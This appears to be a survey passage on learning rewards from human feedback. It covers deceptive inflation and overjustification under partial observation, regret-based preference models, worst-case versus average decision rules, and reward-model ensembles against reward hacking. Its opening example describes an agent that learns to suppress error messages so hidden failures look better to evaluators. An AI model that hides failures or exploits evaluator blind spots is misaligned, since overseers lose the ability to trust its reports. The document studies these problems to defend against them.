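In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for graphics processors. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another 1. If the log shows only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time and evaluators find these two explanations equally likely. They value such a log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for the hidden failure.

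| After installing the driver | True expected return | Apparent expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on these comparisons favours the agent that hides errors, because its failures look better than they are. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs here whenever evaluators put the probability of a hidden failure below 5/6, so even an evaluator who is 80% sure that there is a hidden failure would reward the agent that hides errors.

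More suspicious evaluators can cause a different problem. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. Evaluators who are 90% sure of a hidden failure value the resulting log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with visible errors has a true and apparent return of −2.5, so the agent learns to do that instead. It gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

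If no truly optimal policy looks best, then the learned policy, which does look best, must have more overestimation or less underestimation than an optimal one. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus any overestimation minus any underestimation. The learned policy has a higher apparent return than an optimal policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger.

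The obvious remedy is to model the evaluators' beliefs. Even if the learner knows these beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons, the return functions that fit have the form

G + G' + c,

where G is the true return, c is a constant, and G' is any return function that comes from some reward and averages to zero under the evaluators' beliefs for every observation. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons reveal only the average value of these two successes. If evaluators find both equally likely, adding 20 to one and subtracting 20 from the other changes none of their answers. A reward that adds 20 to success with suppressed errors would again lead the agent to hide failures.

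Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators and exact choice probabilities, in two settings of the CUDA example and two of a similar example in which an agent installs the NumPy package. Ignoring the evaluators' limited view led to a suboptimal policy in all four cases, while modelling their beliefs led to the optimal policy in three. The exception was the case in the table above, where the agent still hid errors. The second CUDA case had the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity, because unambiguous logs give enough information about the rewards of individual states to distinguish the possible explanations.

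In practice, nobody knows evaluators' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than the results on discount factors but doesn't contradict them, because the theorem measures error in units of return, and without ambiguity two feasible return functions cannot differ greatly. The constant of proportionality can still be large when the comparisons barely determine some part of the return.

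### Judging by regret instead of summed reward

People who see everything may still judge behaviour by something other than its summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two fragments of behaviour that both have a summed reward of −2, although one has a regret of 4. This can happen when every step costs 1 and the agent takes two steps away from its goal in the first fragment but two steps towards it in the second. The first fragment has a regret of 4 because the agent wastes those two steps and the two it needs to return. Most people would presumably prefer the second fragment, but the usual Bradley-Terry model predicts indifference.

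Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). It replaces rewards with advantages, so that the probability of preferring fragment σ1 to σ2 is

exp(β Σ_σ1 A*(s, a)) / [exp(β Σ_σ1 A*(s, a)) + exp(β Σ_σ2 A*(s, a))].

Here A*(s, a) is the advantage Q*(s, a) − max_b Q*(s, b), and each sum runs over the steps of one fragment. The sum is never positive, and its negative is the fragment's regret. The two models agree when transitions are deterministic and both fragments start in the same state and continue to the end of the episode. They differ mainly when people judge unfinished behaviour or when luck affects the outcome.

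It follows from the definition that regret comparisons identify the optimal policies. A single step has zero regret exactly when its action is optimal, so a person who never errs always prefers an optimal action to a suboptimal one in the same state and has no preference between two optimal ones. By comparing all actions in each state, the learner finds every optimal action and thus every optimal policy. This also resolves the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, because someone who judges by regret prefers the safe action even when the gamble happens to win.

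With Bradley-Terry noise and a known β, comparisons of single steps determine all the advantages, because the log-odds give the differences between advantages and the best action in every state has an advantage of zero. Noisy regret comparisons therefore leave the same ambiguity about the reward as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whereas noisy comparisons of summed reward can leave less. When comparisons are error-free, however, they are more informative about good behaviour under the regret model than under the summed-reward model.

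If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner mistakes advantages for rewards. Suppose a person whose reward is r_cell compares the first step of two walks in the corridor. With β = 1, they prefer "right" to "stay" 73% of the time, because staying makes cell 3 unreachable. The learner wrongly infers that the action "right" itself earns 1 more reward than "stay".

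This mistake does no harm in the original corridor, because maximising the sum of advantages still leads to the walk. But if the two actions swap effects, the agent still presses "right" first and misses cell 3, as it did with the mean reward for an optimal demonstrator.

The 2022 work reports that the regret model predicted human preferences better than summed reward did, and that the rewards learned with it performed better. This held for various amounts of human data. The work did not include tests with deep learning, so these results do not settle which model suits large neural networks. The regret model is also harder to use, because the learner must re-estimate optimal values whenever its reward changes. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), contrastive preference learning avoids this by learning a policy directly from preferences. The same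 paper notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models on human feedback follows from either preference model.

Another option is to change how people answer instead of changing the model. Knox and colleagues suggested using the interface to nudge people towards a chosen preference model, and the 2025 paper pursues this idea. If this works, a learner could keep the simpler summed-reward model and ask people to judge accordingly. This can only help with feedback the learner has yet to collect.

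## Comparing the strategies on the same problems

Suppose a learner makes one choice among three actions, and the feasible set contains two rewards, r1 = (1, 0, 0.6) and r2 = (0, 1, 0.6). The feedback doesn't determine whether the person prefers the first action or the second, but the third is a compromise that earns 0.6 under either reward. The table gives the regret of each action.

| If the target is | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
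|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| r2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

A learner that optimizes an arbitrary feasible reward plays action 1 or action 2, and has a regret of 1 if it picked the wrong reward. The worst-case rule plays action 3 and has a regret of 0.4 under either reward. No mixture of actions has a lower worst-case regret, because the regrets under the two rewards add up to 1 for actions 1 and 2 and to 0.8 for action 3. The total for any mixture is therefore at least 0.8, so its regret is at least 0.4 under one of the rewards.

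The average rule needs weights. If r1 has weight w, the average regret is 1 − w for action 1, w for action 2 and 0.4 for action 3. The rule therefore plays action 3 when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. When w is 0.8, it plays action 1.

| Strategy | Plays | Average regret at 0.5 and 0.5 | Average regret at 0.8 and 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy r1 | action 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Deploy r2 | action 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
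| Worst-case rule | action 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average rule, equal weights | action 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average rule, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | action 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Compare actions 1 and 2 first | the preferred one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test for exact agreement rejects this feedback because the two rewards have different best actions.

The last row assumes that the person never errs. The question is then worth 0.4 in units of reward to a worst-case learner, but only 0.2 to a learner with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the person follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the answer is right 73% of the time. After one answer, a learner that started with equal weights gives the favoured reward a weight of 0.73, switches to the matching action and expects to lose 0.27. The same answer doesn't change the worst-case rule's choice of action 3, because both rewards are still possible. If the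 rule discards a reward once the answers are 20 times more likely under the other, it switches from action 3 only when one action leads by three answers.

### Are weights more arbitrary than a bound?

Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst-case rule because they have no probability distribution over rewards and know only that r* is in R_F. But their paper *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* notes that the rule needs a bound on rewards, and that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces. This bias can be large enough to change the choice. In the three-action problem, multiplying r2 by a positive constant c while leaving r1 unchanged preserves the person's preferences under r2, but it can change which action each rule selects.

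| c | Average rule, equal weights | Worst-case rule | Guaranteed loss of the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 3 | action 3 | 0.40 |
| 1.4 | action 3 | action 2 with probability 0.14, otherwise action 3 | 0.48 |
| 2 | action 2 | action 2 with probability 0.29, otherwise action 3 | 0.57 |
| 10 | action 2 | action 2 with probability 0.78, otherwise action 3 | 0.87 |

The average rule keeps action 3 until c reaches 1.5 and then switches completely. The worst-case rule begins to move as soon as c exceeds 1, but does so gradually.

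For the average rule, doubling r2 has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to r1, because only the product of weight and size matters. Someone who finds r2 twice as likely will therefore deploy the same policy as someone who thinks it has twice as much at stake. The worst-case rule has no weights, so how much each candidate counts depends only on its size. If the feedback fits every positive multiple of a reward, the largest regret comes from the largest multiple that the bound allows. The choice of bound is thus no less arbitrary than the choice of prior, though it is easier to overlook.

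Two reasonable bounds on the reward can lead the same rule to different actions. Lazzati and Metelli keep each entry of the reward between 0 and 1, while Kim and colleagues require non-negative entries that sum to one. Suppose the original environment had two more actions that the new one lacks, each worth 0.8 under r1 and 0 under r2. The largest entry is 1 in both rewards, so the first bound gives them equal weight, and both rules play action 3. To meet the second bound, we have to divide r1 by 3.2 but r2 by only 1.6, which doubles r2's weight relative to r1. The two unavailable actions therefore change the average rule's choice to action 2.

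Normalisation also affects how strict the feedback is. Kim and colleagues note that changing the reward scale requires rescaling the bounds on the demonstrators' losses. In their grid experiment, each reward function had to divide a total of 1 among 2,000 state-action pairs, and each demonstrator could lose up to 0.1. Their returns are weighted averages of the reward function's values, so no policy can lose more than the largest value. The bound could therefore rule out a reward function only if that function assigned more than 0.1 to a single pair.

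For a single decision, we could divide each reward by the difference between the best and worst returns possible in the new environment. Regret then measures the fraction of that difference that is lost, and actions that are no longer available don't affect it. However, this gives a person who barely cares about the outcome as much influence as one who cares a great deal.

Weights are easiest to defend when they come from data about other people. If earlier users faced the same choice and 80% of them turned out to have r1, a weight of 0.8 for the next user is a reasonable estimate. Often a rough estimate is enough. In the original problem, action 1 has the lowest average regret for every w above 0.6, so two people who estimate w at 0.7 and 0.9 would choose the same action. They would choose different actions if their estimates were 0.55 and 0.65.

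### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* also argues that worst-case methods can be too conservative. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, action 3 has twice the average regret of action 1. If r2 had a probability of only 1%, action 3 would have 40 times the average regret of action 1, and the worst-case rule would still choose it.

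This caution loses more when the compromise, action 3, is worth less. If action 3 is worth v, with v above 0.5, the two rules agree whenever w is between 1 − v and v. When v is 0.9, they agree for every w from 0.1 to 0.9, so the objection has little force. When v is 0.51, they agree only if w is between 0.49 and 0.51. The worst-case rule then accepts a guaranteed loss of 0.49, which is only slightly less than the average loss of 0.5 from tossing a coin between actions 1 and 2.

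It also matters who bears repeated losses. Suppose a learner makes this choice 1,000 times for one person and gets no further feedback. The target is the same every time, so the total loss is either 0 or 1,000 with action 1, and 400 with action 3. Repetition is therefore no reason for the learner to be less cautious. But if it chooses once for each of 1,000 people, and each has an independent 20% chance of having r2, the total loss with action 1 is about 200 and almost certainly less than 250. The average rule is clearly better here, provided that we accept a loss of 1 for some people in exchange for gains to the rest.

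Brown and colleagues' objective gives weight λ to the average and 1 − λ to the worst outcomes, so a user can choose how to balance the two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the worst 20% of outcomes as the tail, it selects action 3 when λ is below 0.75.

### What a learner can compute

Finding one feasible reward takes little computation. In a small environment, the linear program of Kim and colleagues has one unknown for each state-action pair and one for each state, for a total of 2,400 in their grid. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time, and the learner then solves one planning problem.

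The average rule also ends with one ordinary planning problem, but the learner first has to sample many rewards to estimate the mean, unless one of the closed-form means applies.

For the worst-case rule, even checking a single policy π can be difficult. The learner has to find

max_(r∈R_F) [J*(r; p') − ⟨d^π, r⟩].

The expression in brackets is convex in r. A convex function is usually easy to minimise over a convex set, because any local minimum is also global. But it can have many local maxima, and its global maximum is at a corner of the set. The rewards in Lazzati and Metelli's road simulation could in principle have 12 · 3 · 5 = 180 separate entries, and a cube with 180 dimensions has about 10^54 corners. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* says that worst-case planning is generally hard because it requires maximising a convex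 function. Particular problems can still be easy.

The same quantity can be written as the maximum of ⟨d' − d^π, r⟩ over both r and a competing visitation distribution d'. When R_F is a polytope, finding either one with the other fixed is a linear program, so a learner could alternate between the two. However, this process can stop at a local maximum below the global one, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

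The difficulty disappears if there is a short list of candidates r_1, …, r_K. The learner solves one planning problem for each candidate to get J*(r_i; p'), and then a linear program that minimises t subject to

J*(r_i; p') − ⟨d, r_i⟩ ≤ t for every i,

where d ranges over the visitation distributions that the new environment permits. The three-action problem is of this kind.

Rob-ReL avoids the difficulty by predicting a difference in return, which is linear in the reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of iterations it needs grows polynomially, but their bound is very loose. With the dimensions of the road simulation, six pieces of feedback and ε = ξ = 0.1, the bound is about 26 billion iterations, ignoring constant factors, while the simulation used 1,200.

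### Ensembles of reward models

Much of the experimental evidence on averages and worst cases comes from language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then optimise a language model against it. A common defence against over-optimisation is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Taking the mean score corresponds to the average rule with equal weights. Taking the lowest score for each answer gives a version of the worst-case rule that uses reward instead of regret.

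Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared these two rules with a third, which uses the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A larger reward model replaced the human judge, so the true quality was known. In some runs, 25% of the comparisons were mislabeled to imitate disagreement among people.

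The first test used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With correct labels, all three rules improved the final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and none over-optimised with n as high as 12,500. With wrong labels in the data, the gain rose to as much as 75%, but the mean over-optimised while the two conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

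Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time.

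Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds produced summaries that beat those of the original language model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, although conservative rules had a slight advantage with smaller models on the summarisation task.

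Using the lowest score can go wrong because comparisons only partially identify a reward model's scores. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt does not change how it compares answers to that prompt. In the three-action problem, adding 5 to every entry of r2 gives (5, 6, 5.6). The lowest scores are then (1, 0, 0.6), the same as r1, so the learner plays action 1 and ignores r2. The mean still favours action 3. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

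### Results from 2026

More recent theory connects these rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider an opponent who can replace the learner's beliefs about an answer's reward with more pessimistic ones. The opponent pays a price for doing so, equal to τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new beliefs are from the old. If r is the uncertain reward of the answer, its value after the opponent's best move is

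−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)].

This value approaches the mean reward as τ grows and the lowest possible reward as τ goes to zero. In the three-action problem with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, action 1 has a value close to 0.8 when τ is large and close to 0 when τ is tiny. Action 3 is always worth 0.6, so it is worth more than action 1 when τ is below about 0.53.

If the reward is normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. This is the third rule Coste and colleagues tested, with the weight on the variance set to 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, which avoids choosing another parameter. They acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. The normal approximation can be far too pessimistic. At τ = 0.05, it gives action 1 a value of −0.8, although no candidate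 puts it below 0. The exact formula still needs a common zero point for all candidates, so adding a constant to r2 would distort its result too.

The formula does not help if every reward model makes the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the performance of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models that the training process could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If that average equals the true reward, nothing is lost in the limit, but adding models does not remove any bias in the average.

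Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly extra models stop helping. If each of J evaluators has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. For best-of-n sampling, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected loss in quality by 2√(2v log n), where v limits how widely the average error can vary. Increasing n from 10 to 10,000 answers doubles this bound.

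They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the evaluators' scores alone. If we add any function h of the answer to its quality and subtract h from every evaluator's error, the scores stay the same. Agreement among evaluators is therefore no evidence that they are right. An outside measure of quality can help, but if it is noisy, its noise looks like an error that all the evaluators share. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, solve this problem.

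*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with the average judgement of four language models from different developers as its reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward continued to rise. This shows that evaluators from different developers can still leave errors for training to exploit, although it was not a clean test of independent judges because one of the four was the model being trained.

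### Low training error and poor behaviour

A reward model can be accurate on its training distribution and still lead to bad behaviour. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for moving away from the original language model. If π_base is the original model and the penalty has weight τ, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

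π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

Suppose π_base gives a useless answer once in 1,000 times. The true reward is 0 for this answer and 0.5 for every other, and a learned reward is correct except that it gives the useless answer 1. The learned reward's average error on answers from π_base is only 0.001. At τ = 1, the new policy gives the useless answer 0.16% of the time, so the error does almost no harm. At τ = 0.1, it gives that answer 13% of the time, and at τ = 0.05 it does so 96% of the time and loses nearly all the available reward.

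Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the harm is at most proportional to the root-mean-square error of the learned reward under π_base. But if rewards are between −1 and 1, the factor in their worst-case bound can reach 7.4 at τ = 1 and about 5 billion at τ = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the penalty is strong or the training error is extremely small.

They also warn that the gap between the learned and true rewards can grow without limit even when the training loss is as low as possible. A large gap is not always harmful, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt can make the gap arbitrarily large, but the constant cancels when we compute the policy's probabilities. Errors are dangerous when they change the order of answers to the same prompt, especially answers that the original model rarely writes.

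### Ambiguity or too little data?

These experiments mix partial identifiability with sampling error. The wrong labels in the tests by Coste and colleagues are sampling error. The better answer still wins 75% of its comparisons, so enough new labels for each pair would show which answer the judge prefers. The advantage of conservative rules in these tests therefore supports caution when labels are noisy, but it doesn't show how well such rules handle rewards that no amount of data can distinguish.

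*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses the worst case mainly to guard against sampling error. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the policy implies a reward for each answer. The method trains several policies on different parts of the data. It subtracts each policy's average implied reward over recorded answers to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary constants, and then takes the lowest reward across policies. Where the data are sparse, the policies are likely to disagree, which lowers this minimum. However, the policies may still agree if every part of the data leaves the same question open.

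The results of Eisenstein and colleagues are closer to partial identifiability, since their reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data but favoured different answers after optimisation. A large enough sample from the same source would show which model is right about rare answers, such as the useless one above, but not about answers that the data never contain.

But an ensemble contains only the rewards that training finds. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. After reinforcement learning, they made up roughly 50% of the answers from policies trained with three of the five reward models, and from the policy trained with the ensemble. The same problem occurs in the three-action example if five training runs all settle on r1. The models then agree, the learner chooses action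 1 whether it maximizes the mean or the lowest score, and it loses 1 if the target is r2.

The poor results of the lowest score are therefore only weak evidence against the worst-case rule, which takes the maximum regret over all of R_F. A fairer test would search for rewards that fit the comparisons equally well but disagree as much as possible about the new answers. Rob-ReL does this in small environments to find the two ends of its interval.
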